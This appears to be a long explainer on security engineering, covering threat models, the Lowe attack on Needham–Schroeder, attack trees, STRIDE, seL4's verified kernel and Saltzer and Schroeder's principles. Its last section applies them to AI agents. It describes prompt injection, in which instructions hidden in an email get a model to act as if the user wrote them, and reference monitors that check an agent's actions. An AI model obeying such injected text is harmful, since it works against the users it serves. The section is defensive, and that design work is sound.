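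The assumptions are easier to doubt when they are written out like this than when they are summed up as "Nobody can guess the password." Morris and Thompson's survey shows that the statement about entropy is false for people who choose their own passwords, because even a random string of six lower-case letters has only 28 bits. The limit on guesses assumes that the attacker has to use the login page. If he steals the file of hashes, he can guess as fast as his own computers allow, so the story needs another sentence about the file.

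Coral calls the exercise "screwy" advice that probably won't work, and says she is "wildly guessing" that it trains the harder skill. Yudkowsky did not report any trial of it. He said he was trying something similar for AI alignment, which was his real reason for describing the exercise.

### Are these really two skills?

Yudkowsky made a claim about defences and a claim about people. His claim about defences is that removing an assumption differs from blocking an attack. Security specialists who don't use his terms say much the same. For example, isopenbsdsecu.re's *Development practises*, a critical review of OpenBSD, quotes a view that defences should eliminate whole classes of bug instead of particular attack techniques. Designers can check whether a change removes an assumption by listing what has to be true before and after it, without judging anyone's talent.

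Coral claims that deep security is a distinct ability, which many people, possibly including Amber, may never acquire. Amber says the difference looks to her like a matter of degree. Coral answers that "real-world categories are often fuzzy" but that she still sees two kinds of thinking. As an example, she cites rules that force users to mix letters, digits and symbols in their passwords. She guesses that whoever popularized those rules was thinking differently from whoever first proposed measuring entropy.

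John Maxwell, who had recently taken a computer-security course, replied on LessWrong that the evidence for this was thin. He thought ordinary paranoia and the deeper kind lay on a continuum. He attributed the password rules to the fact that checking for a digit is much easier to program than measuring entropy. Yudkowsky had also relied on Schneier's remark that the mindset is hard to teach, but as far as Maxwell could tell, Schneier mostly taught students of government and law. The exam scores in the course Maxwell took had a single peak, whereas a talent that people either have or lack might produce two.

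The exam scores are weak evidence. They come from one class, and the exam may have tested knowledge more than talent. Even two equally large groups with normally distributed, equally spread scores would produce two peaks in the combined scores only if their averages were more than two standard deviations apart. But Yudkowsky offered no measurements, so the burden of proof is still his. The history of password hashing doesn't help him much either. Morris and Thompson found the deep idea in a book and thought it obvious. It may have taken an unusual person to invent it, but ordinary programmers could use it, and Coral herself advises them to learn the deep ideas that others have worked out.

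Maxwell also thought the dialogue focused on the wrong problem, because in his experience most organizations lacked even ordinary paranoia. One of his employers hired expensive consultants after a major data breach but still didn't take a basic step that would have prevented another breach of the same kind. Another had a security team, but attackers got in because an engineer had used the standard print function on a web page instead of the version that makes users' text harmless. Searching the code for the standard function would have found the mistake.

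## Who is the attacker, and what can they do?

Coral's limit of a trillion guesses assumes an attacker who gives up within a month. A government that wanted one person's mail might keep trying for years, so the same login page can be secure against a bored teenager but not against a spy agency. Schneier (1999) argued in *Attack Trees* that "security" means nothing without answers to questions such as "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?"

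A threat model states in writing what the attacker wants, what he can do and what he can't do. Coral's attacker wants to log in as somebody else and can submit guesses to the login page, but he can't read the file of hashes. A designer has to assume limits like this one because no system withstands an attacker who can do anything, though any of these assumptions may be false.

Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling at Microsoft, noted on a company blog that some people who ask "what's your threat model?" want to know which attackers you are trying to stop. Microsoft's engineers used the term to mean the attacks you are trying to stop.

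### An attacker who owns the network

Public-key encryption gives each user two keys. Alice publishes one, which anybody can use to encrypt a message to her, and keeps the other secret, because it decrypts those messages. This defeats someone who only listens. Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, considered a "saboteur" who interferes as well, and they made these assumptions about him:

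- He can obtain any message that crosses the network, and can send messages under other people's names.
- He is a legitimate user, so he can start conversations with others and they can start conversations with him.
- He can't break the encryption, tamper with the directory of public keys or learn anyone else's secret key.

Most people who analyse protocols now use this model. Paulson (2022) explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that they assume perfect encryption because no protocol could be secure without it, and because they are looking for attacks that bypass the cipher. The saboteur can also delete messages, so they can prove only that nothing goes wrong during a conversation, not that it will finish.

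In Dolev and Yao's first example, the saboteur reads an encrypted secret without breaking the cipher. Alice sends Bob a secret encrypted with Bob's key, with her name on the outside. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the secret with the key of whoever is named as the sender and returning it. The saboteur intercepts Alice's message and replaces her name with his own, so Bob encrypts the secret with the saboteur's key and sends it to him. Alice can prevent this by putting her name inside the encrypted part, where Bob can compare it with the name on the outside. Dolev and Yao proved that this version is secure against their saboteur.

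They then added another layer of encryption, which made the protocol insecure. Each person now encrypts the secret, attaches a name and encrypts the result again. The saboteur takes Bob's reply to Alice, treats the whole package as his own encrypted secret, attaches his name and sends it to Alice with the required outer encryption. Alice follows the rules, removing both layers and returning the contents encrypted with his key. This leaves him with the original secret under only one layer of Alice's encryption, which he can remove by repeating the trick.

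Because the flaw is hard to see, Dolev and Yao distrusted informal arguments that a protocol was safe. They worked out procedures for deciding whether a protocol is safe if it belongs to either of two restricted families.

### A protocol that failed after 17 years

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, had already published a protocol that lets two people confirm each other's identity. It uses nonces, which are random numbers that their maker uses only once. If Alice and Bob already have each other's public keys, it takes three messages:

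1. Alice sends Bob her nonce and her name, encrypted with Bob's key.
2. Bob sends Alice her nonce and one of his own, encrypted with Alice's key.
3. Alice sends Bob his nonce, encrypted with Bob's key.

Only Bob can read the first message, so when Alice gets her nonce back she knows that Bob has answered. Only Alice can read the second message, so when Bob gets his nonce back he concludes that he is talking to Alice.

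*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed that Bob's conclusion can be wrong. The attack begins when Alice starts an ordinary conversation with Charlie, a legitimate but dishonest user.

| Step | Sender and receiver | Contents | Encrypted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Charlie | Alice's nonce, Alice's name | Charlie's key |
| 2 | Charlie, posing as Alice, to Bob | Alice's nonce, Alice's name | Bob's key |
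| 3 | Bob to Alice, but Charlie intercepts it | Alice's nonce, Bob's nonce | Alice's key |
| 4 | Charlie to Alice | The message from step 3, unopened | Alice's key |
| 5 | Alice to Charlie | Bob's nonce | Charlie's key |
| 6 | Charlie, posing as Alice, to Bob | Bob's nonce | Bob's key |

Charlie can't read Bob's message in step 3, so he forwards it to Alice, who reads it for him. She is expecting a reply from Charlie that contains her nonce and a new one, and the forwarded message contains both. At the end, Alice correctly believes she is talking to Charlie, but Bob wrongly believes he is talking to Alice.

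Charlie also knows both nonces, which earlier writers had suggested using to authenticate later messages. If Bob is a bank, Charlie can send him the two nonces with an instruction to move £1,000 from Alice's account to Charlie's.

In Lowe's repair, Bob adds his own name to the second message. When Charlie forwards it, Alice sees Bob's name where she expects Charlie's and stops. Charlie can't open the message to alter it, and he can't write a new one because he doesn't know Bob's nonce.

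Lowe at first only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe. In *Breaking and fixing the Needham-Schroeder public key protocol using FDR* (1996), he used FDR, a program that checks a model of a system against a specification. FDR found the attack on the original protocol and, in a small system, no attack on the repaired one. Lowe then proved that if the small system is secure, a system of any size is too.

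### Was the protocol wrong?

Needham and Schroeder explicitly assumed an intruder with a computer on every communication path, who could alter, replay and invent messages, and they admitted that this might seem extreme. But their service was for people who "choose to communicate securely", which excludes Charlie.

Paulson recalls that Needham was "jolly annoyed" by the attack, since the protocol did what its designers had set out to do. Paulson agrees, and says that almost nobody noticed the assumptions in the 1978 paper.

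This is a good defence of the proof, but a weaker one of the design. It is reasonable to assume honest participants in a laboratory where all the users are colleagues, but a bank can't assume that all its customers are honest. For another protocol in the same paper, Needham and Schroeder explained that a server's reply must name the intended recipient, because otherwise an intruder could substitute someone else, yet they left Bob's name out of his reply. In 1995 Needham, writing with Ross Anderson, used this protocol as an example of a serious error that people had taken a long time to find.

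Paulson also describes the opposite mistake, in which researchers give the attacker powers that nobody could have. Since new attacks earn prestige, some researchers published ones in which the victim accepts two nonces in a field with room for one. A student at a conference presented an attack that put random junk in a field meant for the time. The receiver's check would almost certainly have rejected the junk, but a database that researchers used to test their tools had accepted the attack.

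### Why short protocols go wrong

In *Programming Satan's computer*, Anderson and Needham compared Lowe's attack to a trick that the mathematician John Conway had pointed out. Anyone can beat a grandmaster at postal chess, or at least draw, by playing two of them at once, as White against one and Black against the other, and relaying their moves. A protocol may have only three messages, but the attacker can run it many times at once with different people and move messages between the runs.

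Most real failures were simpler. One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to work while its main computers were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card. A criminal found that he could change the account number on his own card to somebody else's and withdraw their money with his own PIN. He didn't have to break the encryption because nothing connected the PIN to the account. In a system that sold tokens for prepaid electricity meters, the designers protected the amount on the token but not the price per unit, so people could make tokens with a tiny price that kept a meter running almost for ever.

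Anderson and Needham concluded that a message should contain everything its meaning depends on, such as who sent it, whom it is for and which request it answers. Designers often left out names to shorten the part they had to encrypt. Anderson and Needham didn't claim their rules were necessary or sufficient, and they thought mathematical methods were useful too. But in their experience, most of the work of a formal proof was writing the protocol down precisely, and any bug was then usually obvious. Coral's advice to write out the safety story relies on the same effect.

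### Attack trees

Most systems are larger than a three-message protocol, so engineers have developed ways to organize the search for attacks. In Schneier's attack trees, the attacker's goal is at the top and the ways of reaching it branch out below. Some branches are alternatives, and the attacker will choose the cheapest. Others are steps the attacker must all complete, so their costs add up.

Schneier's example was a safe. In this cut-down version, the costs of bribery and threats are his, and the others are invented for illustration. The thief can choose any of four methods:

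- Bribe the person who knows the combination: $20,000.
- Threaten that person: $60,000.
- Find the combination written down: $75,000.
- Eavesdrop: $70,000. This takes two steps, planting a listening device ($25,000) and getting the person to say the combination aloud ($45,000).

The cheapest way to open the safe is to bribe the employee, which costs $20,000. If the owner pays the employee more, so that a bribe would have to be $80,000, the cheapest attack becomes a threat, at $60,000. Raising the cost of bribery by $60,000 has raised the cost of opening the safe by only $40,000.

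The calculation covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. If a thief can cut the safe open with $10,000 worth of tools, opening it costs no more than $10,000, whether or not the tree includes that attack. So even if every figure in a tree is right, the result is the most that an attacker has to spend, and the true cost may be much lower.

Which branches of an attack tree matter also depends on the attacker. Schneier noted that organized criminals may accept the risk of prison, while bored graduate students don't usually bribe or blackmail anyone. He also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. Recording what PGP users typed was far easier than breaking even the shorter encryption keys, although users worried about key length.

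### STRIDE and the four questions

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal, whereas Microsoft's method starts with the software. In 1999 two Microsoft employees, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, described six kinds of threat in an internal document, and engineers remember them by the initials STRIDE. Microsoft's *stride chart* (2007) matches each kind with the security property it violates.

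| Threat | Property it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Collecting a car by giving its owner's surname |
| Tampering | Integrity | Resetting the date on which a file last changed |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying that you sent an email |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Printing everyone's passwords on every terminal |
| Denial of service | Availability | Crashing a computer with unusual network packets |
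| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Taking over the supervisor from an ordinary account |

Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, explains how teams used the list. They drew a diagram of the running code, the stored data, the people and systems outside the team's control, and the data flows between all of these. They marked the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts with different privileges. Then they went through each element and considered the threats its type usually faces. For example, they asked whether someone could delete entries from a log to hide their actions.

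A typical diagram had between 10 and 150 elements. If all six threats applied to every element, the largest would produce 900 questions. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a different method, lists this "threat explosion" among STRIDE's known weaknesses, along with its failure to rank threats or identify the attacker. Lowe's attack illustrates the last weakness. An engineer using STRIDE would ask whether somebody could pose as Alice, but nothing in the list would prompt the engineer to consider that a legitimate user might be dishonest.

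Shostack's later four questions, which appear in the *Threat Modeling Manifesto* by Braiterman, Shostack, Marcil and colleagues, follow the same order as the four steps of his 2008 process. A team answers the first, "What are we working on?", with a diagram and the second, "What can go wrong?", with a list of threats. It then decides what to do about each threat, and finally asks whether it did "a good enough job".

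### Should people try to think like an attacker?

Microsoft wanted the teams that built each feature to analyse it themselves, so that everyone would consider security early. According to Shostack, this went badly at first. Some versions of the process had as many as 11 steps. In one step, engineers had to list their assets, which is hard for people writing, say, a graphics library. Words such as "repudiation" made them think the process was only for experts. When teams brainstormed about threats, nobody could tell them how many to find. Shostack reckoned that most of the people involved had received at most two hours' training in the last few years.

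The teams had also heard the advice to "think like an attacker". In *Think Like An Attacker?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack objected that most people don't know what matters to an attacker or how he approaches a problem. When he challenged people to think like a professional chef, most had no idea how to plan a menu or cook a hundred dinners in an hour. People were also embarrassed to admit that they couldn't think like an attacker. In *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake*, he recalled a Microsoft developer who called him an idiot in 2006 and demanded useful advice. The developer offered to read a book about attackers if Shostack would write the features customers were paying for while he read.

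John Kelsey, a former consultant, defended the advice in a comment on the first post. He had often found major problems by asking a system's designer "why can't I do X" two or three times. The designers often had all the information they needed, but they had been looking for reasons why attacks were impossible. This is good evidence that a change of viewpoint finds flaws, but the new viewpoint came from Kelsey, so his experience supports having an outsider question the designer more than it supports telling the designer to imagine being a criminal.

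Schneier's attack trees depend on the skill that Shostack didn't want to assume. The central step is to think of every attack on each goal, then give the tree to someone else who may think of more. Schneier said this took practice and "a certain mindset". The *Threat Modeling Manifesto* denies that threat modelling depends on a "unique mindset" and says everyone can do it.

Shostack's advice is better for thousands of developers with two hours' training, because they know their own software and can follow a list. But Microsoft built its list from flaws already reported, so the list is least useful against a new kind of attack. When Schneier (2008), in *Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, recommended Shostack's paper as interesting, readers objected that some attacks can't be imagined in advance. Shostack replied that almost any program has plenty of boring flaws, such as poor input checking, and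 that people should find those first.

### Do structured methods find more threats?

I found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares the threats people find using a structured method with those they find by imagination alone. In 2008, Shostack claimed only that Microsoft's approach was useful, not that it was the right one.

Earlier experiments mostly tested structured methods on their own or against each other. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how many valid threats per hour 57 master's students found with STRIDE. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared two versions of STRIDE, and most of the participants were new to the method.

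The industrial case in *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) shows how threat counts can mislead. One team used STRIDE and documented 27 threats. Another used a variant that steers people towards fewer threats, and documented 13. The assessors accepted 12 from the first team and all 13 from the second. They didn't accept the first team's other 15 because those lacked enough detail to assess, not because they were wrong. Since only one team used each method, the result is weak evidence about which method is better.

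Two papers from 2025 make larger claims on weaker evidence. *ISADM* applies STRIDE to the theft from Bangladesh's central bank, then adds a catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. The combination picked out the techniques the thieves had used, while STRIDE alone gave only generic warnings. But this was an exercise on paper, done when it was already known how the thieves had got in. *AegisShield* describes a tool that uses generative AI to produce threat models in minutes instead of hours or days. The tool generated 8,100 threats and gave 93 of them, about 1 percent, made-up identifiers for the type of attack. That figure doesn't show how many of the threats were real or how many a person would have found without the tool.

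## How few parts can a system's security depend on?

A programmer who protects passwords by hiding the file relies on the code that guards it, the supervisor that runs this code, and the operators who keep the backup tapes. Security specialists call each of these a trusted component, meaning a part whose failure can break the system's security. Unlike in everyday speech, calling a part trusted doesn't imply any reason to think it reliable, so the guard code is trusted even if it is full of bugs.

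The trusted computing base is the set of all trusted components. Its contents depend on what the designer wants to protect. If the programmer stores hashes instead of passwords, an operator who reads a tape can't recover a strong password, so the operators no longer have to be trusted to keep such passwords secret. They still have to be trusted to keep the login system running, because they can delete the file.

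Larger programs contain more mistakes and are harder to examine. In *seL4*, Gernot Heiser (2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, and at that rate 20 million lines would contain 20,000 to 60,000 bugs. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, but a single vulnerability may be enough for an attacker.

### The reference monitor

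Anderson's panel, which in 1972 told the US Air Force to stop patching and rebuild, proposed a design for a small trusted core. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The panel pictured the list as a matrix with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. For example:

| | Payroll file | Daily message | Backup program |
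|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Read | Read | |
| Bob | | Read, write | |
| Operator | | Read | Execute |

Suppose that Alice wants to look at the payroll file.

1. Alice logs in, and the system attaches her identity to every program she starts.
2. Her program asks to read the payroll file.
3. The monitor looks in Alice's row under "Payroll file", finds "Read" and allows the request.
4. The program then tries to change a salary. The monitor finds no "write" in the same cell and refuses.
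5. The program tries to read Bob's memory directly, without asking the supervisor. The monitor has to catch this too, so part of it must be in the hardware, which can check every memory address a program uses.

The panel set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- **Nobody can tamper with it.** An attacker who can change the mechanism can make it allow anything.
- **The system always invokes it.** If some programs skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism, and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to check.
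- **It is small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Multics had failed all three tests. Its processor and supervisor let some requests through without a proper check, Karger and Schell could alter the user names that the checks relied on, and nobody finished searching the large supervisor for outdated code.

The panel applied the same tests to GCOS III, the operating system of the Honeywell 635. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the reference monitor, it failed the test of size, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, including its supporting software.

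Even a perfect reference monitor is only part of the trusted computing base. The panel assumed that the system had identified Alice correctly, that locks and guards protected the machine, that nobody could interfere with the lines to the terminals, and that the hardware worked. If Bob logs in with Alice's password, the monitor will work correctly but apply Alice's permissions to his requests.

### How assumptions add up

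Each trusted component adds at least one assumption to the safety story, and the story is sound only if all of them are true. Suppose that a story has fifty independent assumptions, each 99 percent likely. The probability that they all hold is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

or about 61 percent. A designer who is nearly certain of every sentence should therefore expect to be wrong somewhere about two times in five. With ten such assumptions the probability is 90 percent. To reach 95 percent with fifty, she would need each one to be about 99.9 percent likely.

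Real assumptions are rarely independent. If all fifty are true or false together, perhaps because one careful or careless team handled them all, the story holds 99 percent of the time. If no two can be false at once, their one-percent chances of failure add up, and it holds only 50 percent of the time. Other kinds of dependence can put the probability anywhere between these limits. Shared causes of failure help here because an attacker needs only one false assumption, whereas they ruined the scheme with seven keys because he had to get past every key.

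The figure of 99 percent is even harder to justify. Nobody has a record of a hundred similar compilers, 99 of which contained no exploitable error. The number of assumptions also depends partly on wording, since "the hardware works" could count as one assumption or a thousand. The designer can't assign a probability to an assumption she hasn't noticed, such as the Unix administrators' belief that their passwords were random. The calculation is a useful warning about long lists of assumptions, but 61 percent doesn't measure any system's security.

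### A kernel with a proof

Designers can shorten the list by proving some of the assumptions. The most thorough attempt is seL4, a kernel (the usual modern name for a supervisor) developed by researchers in Australia. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it includes only the functions that must run in the processor's privileged mode. It separates programs' memory, passes messages between them, shares out processor time and controls access.

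In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the seL4 kernel's C code does what its specification describes. They wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do, and generated a more detailed one from a prototype. They proved that every step the detailed specification can take corresponds to a step the abstract one allows, and that every step the C code can take corresponds to one the detailed specification allows. The C code can therefore do nothing outside the abstract specification. The program Isabelle/HOL checked the proofs.

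The proof assumes nothing about how users' programs behave, so it covers malicious ones too. It also covers the kernel's entire input space, which testing can only sample.

| seL4 in 2009 | Amount |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines |
| Assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor) | 600 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proving it | About 20 person-years, 9 of them on general tools and methods |
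| Defects found before the proof of the C code had properly begun | 16 |
| Defects found by that proof | 144 |

The proof took about nine times as much work as writing the kernel and had 23 lines for every line of C. Student projects and an effort to adapt the kernel to another processor had found only a tenth of the 160 known defects in the C code. Most of the defects that the proof uncovered were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or failures to update every part of the code after a change. In one place, the programmers checked for the wrong value when testing whether a device was waiting for attention. Many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The kernel was new, so these proportions might be different for software that has been used for years.

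The earlier proof, which checked the detailed specification against the abstract one, led to about 500 changes to them. About half of these concerned errors in the algorithms or design, such as missing checks on user input.

Klein and colleagues argued that all this was cheap compared with conventional certification, which they estimated would cost $10,000 per line, or $87 million for seL4. The website of their research group, Trustworthy Systems, gives the rule of thumb as $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million. The proof gives much stronger assurance than certification at either price, but the tenfold difference makes the saving hard to judge.

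### What the proof still assumes

In 2009 the seL4 researchers assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the 1,200 lines that start the kernel, the management of the processor's caches (fast memory that holds copies of recently used data) and the hardware were all correct. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, they have since proved that the compiler translates the kernel correctly on 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) and 64-bit RISC-V processors, so they no longer have to assume this on those processors.

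A proof also can't establish that the specification describes what users need. The researchers have partly addressed this by proving that the specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability. Those proofs hold only if the system is configured correctly. If whoever configures it gives an untrusted program permission to write to the payroll file, the kernel will allow it.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a departure from the specification in the kernel's verified code in more than 15 years. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs assume is correct. The foundation promotes the kernel, but it also publishes these defects.

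One of those failures was serious. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm processors, except where the kernel runs in the processor's hypervisor mode. A program with enough permissions could remove a page of memory from use and then request a cache operation on it. The kernel didn't check whether the page was still in use, so the request crashed the whole system. The flaw affected verified versions because the proof assumed that cache operations were correct. Systems built with the project's two standard toolkits don't normally give programs these permissions.

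The same release fixed a worse flaw in a version of seL4 for 64-bit Intel-type processors that no proof covers. The flaw let a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it run their own code inside the kernel. Buyers therefore need to know which version they have. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the combinations of processor and settings that have proofs. None of the proofs covers the start-up code or the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach.

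The proofs for the seL4 kernel now run to well over a million lines, according to Heiser, one of its creators, but they apply only when the kernel uses a single processor core. In 2026 the developers completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm and proved a version for real-time systems correct on RISC-V. For release 17.0.0, also announced in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they audited the code that the proofs leave out and fixed problems, a number of which Anthropic had reported.

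### What a small base leaves out

seL4 now has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, and Heiser puts a typical general-purpose kernel at about a thousand times the size. No single computer runs all of a kernel like Linux, since much of the code is for devices it doesn't have, but the difference is still enormous. He also reports that the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. If a kernel had a specification a thousand times as long as seL4's, the 11 person-years spent on the proof specific to seL4 would become 11 million. Dividing it into a thousand independent modules could in theory cut this to 11,000, but he considers that estimate highly optimistic.

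seL4 stays small by doing very little. It has no file system, no networking and no device drivers (programs that operate hardware such as a network card). Somebody has to write these or bring them in from elsewhere. Heiser admits that building a good system on seL4 takes rare expertise, and that most successful users worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of their university. The kernel nevertheless runs in electric cars made by the Chinese company NIO and in autonomous aircraft. In 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone that used it, and none succeeded. By the Anderson panel's reasoning, their failure proves little, and the proof is much better evidence.

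Changing a verified kernel also takes a lot of work. Klein and colleagues added a faster way for programs to reply to messages. This changed less than 5 percent of the code, but repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17 percent of the original effort, because the new feature invalidated facts that other parts of the proof relied on.

Moving code out of the kernel doesn't necessarily remove it from the trusted computing base. seL4 leaves decisions about allocating memory to an ordinary program, which makes the kernel easier to verify, but Klein and colleagues note that this program is still trusted. If a separate file-system program keeps the payroll file, that program is trusted with the salaries too. But a faulty network driver no longer endangers the salaries, because it has no permission to reach the file system. On an ordinary kernel it would, since the driver runs with the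 same privileges as the rest of the kernel.

Heiser describes LionsOS, which runs on seL4 and can reuse an unmodified Linux driver by running it inside a virtual machine. He argues that the driver then can't compromise the rest of the system, partly because special hardware restricts the memory its device can reach. The seL4 proofs don't cover that hardware, so the designer has to trust it instead of the driver.

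Anderson's panel had accepted a similar exchange. It thought that existing computers could safely answer queries from users with different clearances if those users could do nothing else. But the Air Force couldn't check the software for hidden trap doors, so it would have to trust the people who designed or maintained it, and all of them would need security clearances.

A modern example is the hardware enclave, an area of memory that the processor shields from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. A company that runs its program in an enclave on a rented server doesn't have to trust the server's operating system with its secrets, though the operating system can still stop the program. The company has to trust the processor's maker instead. That is an improvement only if the processor's protection is more reliable than the operating system's, which few customers can check.

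## What were the design principles of the 1970s, and how do they apply to AI systems?

In 1975, nobody knew how to build a general-purpose computer system without flaws. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) offered eight design principles intended to reduce the number of flaws and the damage each flaw could do. Saltzer had drawn up a shorter list the year before from his work on Multics, and Schroeder later co-designed the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, which Lowe broke.

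Most of the examples below come from their paper or from Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*.

| Principle | What the designer should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protective part small and simple | seL4 is small enough for researchers to prove its code correct |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule grants it | A shop's back door stays locked from the outside |
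| Complete mediation | Check every access, every time | If the owner withdraws permission while a file is open, the next attempt to read it fails |
| Open design | Rely on secret keys, not on a secret design | The US government encrypts classified data with AES, a cipher that anyone can study |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys, held separately | A safe-deposit box opens only with the bank's key and the customer's |
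| Least privilege | Give each program and user only the rights the job needs | An administrator takes on special rights to install a program, then gives them up |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | Two badly shielded audio cables in one bundle leak sound into each other |
| Psychological acceptability | Make the protection easy to use correctly | Passwords do badly here, because people share and reuse them |

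Economy of mechanism is close to the Anderson panel's requirement that the checking mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. Fail-safe defaults make mistakes easier to notice. Someone mistakenly left off a list of people who may open a file will complain, but nobody complains when someone is left off a list of people who may not open it.

Saltzer and Schroeder added two principles from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. One, work factor, means comparing the resources an attack requires with those the attacker has. Morris and Thompson's figures for guessing passwords are an example. Saltzer and Schroeder cautioned that most attackers look for a programming error instead, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that takes.

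The second, compromise recording, means ensuring that a break-in leaves evidence. For example, if a flimsy filing cabinet has an unbreakable padlock, a thief has to wreck the cabinet to get inside. On a computer, a clever attacker can erase the evidence, as Karger and Schell did on Multics.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings", not as absolute rules. A designer who breaks one should review that part of the design and either deal with the trouble or confirm that it doesn't matter.

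### What Saltzer changed

Saltzer revised the list 34 years later in a textbook with Kaashoek, *Principles of Computer System Design* (2009). They gave most of the principles a motto, such as "Don't store lunch in the safe with the jewels" for least privilege. They replaced psychological acceptability with "least astonishment", the principle that a security mechanism should behave as its users expect. They also added "minimize secrets", because secrets tend to get out and fewer secrets are easier to replace.

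Separation of privilege disappeared from the list of security principles. Economy of mechanism stayed, alongside a more general principle, "adopt sweeping simplifications", which Smith read as an admission that modern systems had become hopelessly complex. Compromise recording didn't return as a principle, but the book tells designers to log every decision to grant or refuse access and protect the log from tampering.

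Saltzer and Kaashoek also asked why so much software ignored principles that people had understood since the 1970s. Personal computers began as cheap machines for one person, with no network connection, so their makers left out protection. Academics who mostly cooperated with one another ran the early internet. Both later faced adversaries, and designers had to add security to existing systems.

In 2012, Smith judged that five of the eight principles were thriving and three were not. He thought simplicity had no real market, because companies sell new versions by adding features. Complete mediation had suffered because networks divided access decisions among firewalls, spam filters and antivirus programs, none of which had enough information to make them alone. Psychological acceptability was often sacrificed to reduce costs.

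### Instructions and data in one channel

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes the continuation from billions of numbers, called weights. Its developers set these weights by training the model on examples instead of writing rules. An AI agent is a model connected to tools by software that gives the model text, carries out whatever action it requests, such as running a search or sending an email, adds the result to the text, and repeats.

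The user's request and a stranger's email reach the model as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, the stranger hides instructions in the email, and the model may follow them as if the user had written them. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term, says in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that there is no known reliable way to make a model obey instructions in one part of its text while safely processing another.

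*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares prompt injection with an older problem in computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. The telephone network of the 1960s had a similar weakness, since its control tones travelled on the same line as the callers' voices.

Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, or train a filter to detect them. Suppose that a filter stops 99 attempts out of 100 and that its failures are independent. An attacker who tries 100 times gets at least one attempt through with probability

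1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A real attacker does better because he can learn from failed attempts. For this reason, Willison calls 99 percent a failing grade in security. A designer who accepts his argument assumes that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and limits what can happen when it does.

### Which principles transfer to AI agents?

**Least privilege** applies well to AI systems, and many agents violate it. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) observes that an agent can by default call any of its tools at any time, even when an attacker may be controlling it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines 11 real attacks on AI products and finds that at least four involved violations of this principle.

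Least privilege is harder to define for an AI agent than for a phone app. An app's developer knows what the app is for and can list its permissions in advance, but an agent's job changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on item 745 in a list of software issues. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the item, the agent should lose the right to comment. But by then it has read a page that strangers can write on, so it can't safely choose its own new permissions.

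**Fail-safe defaults** transfer easily to AI systems. The software around the model can refuse every action that no rule allows, and a list of allowed actions is much shorter than a list of everything a stranger might ask for. The default also matters when a service goes down. In November 2026, a long Microsoft 365 outage cut AI assistants off from their users' mail and files. Afterwards, *Single Point of Everything; 4 Important Questions*, from Purdue University's security research centre CERIAS, advised companies to find out which security controls block traffic when they fail and which let it through unchecked.

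**Complete mediation** works better for some agents than for others. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies the 1970s reference monitor directly, with a monitor outside the model checking every request the agent makes. This suits an agent that acts only through named tools, such as "send email" with a recipient and a message. An agent that clicks and types in a web browser is harder to check, because the position of a click on the screen reveals little about its effect. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that checks the messages the browser sends to the website, which show what the click would do.

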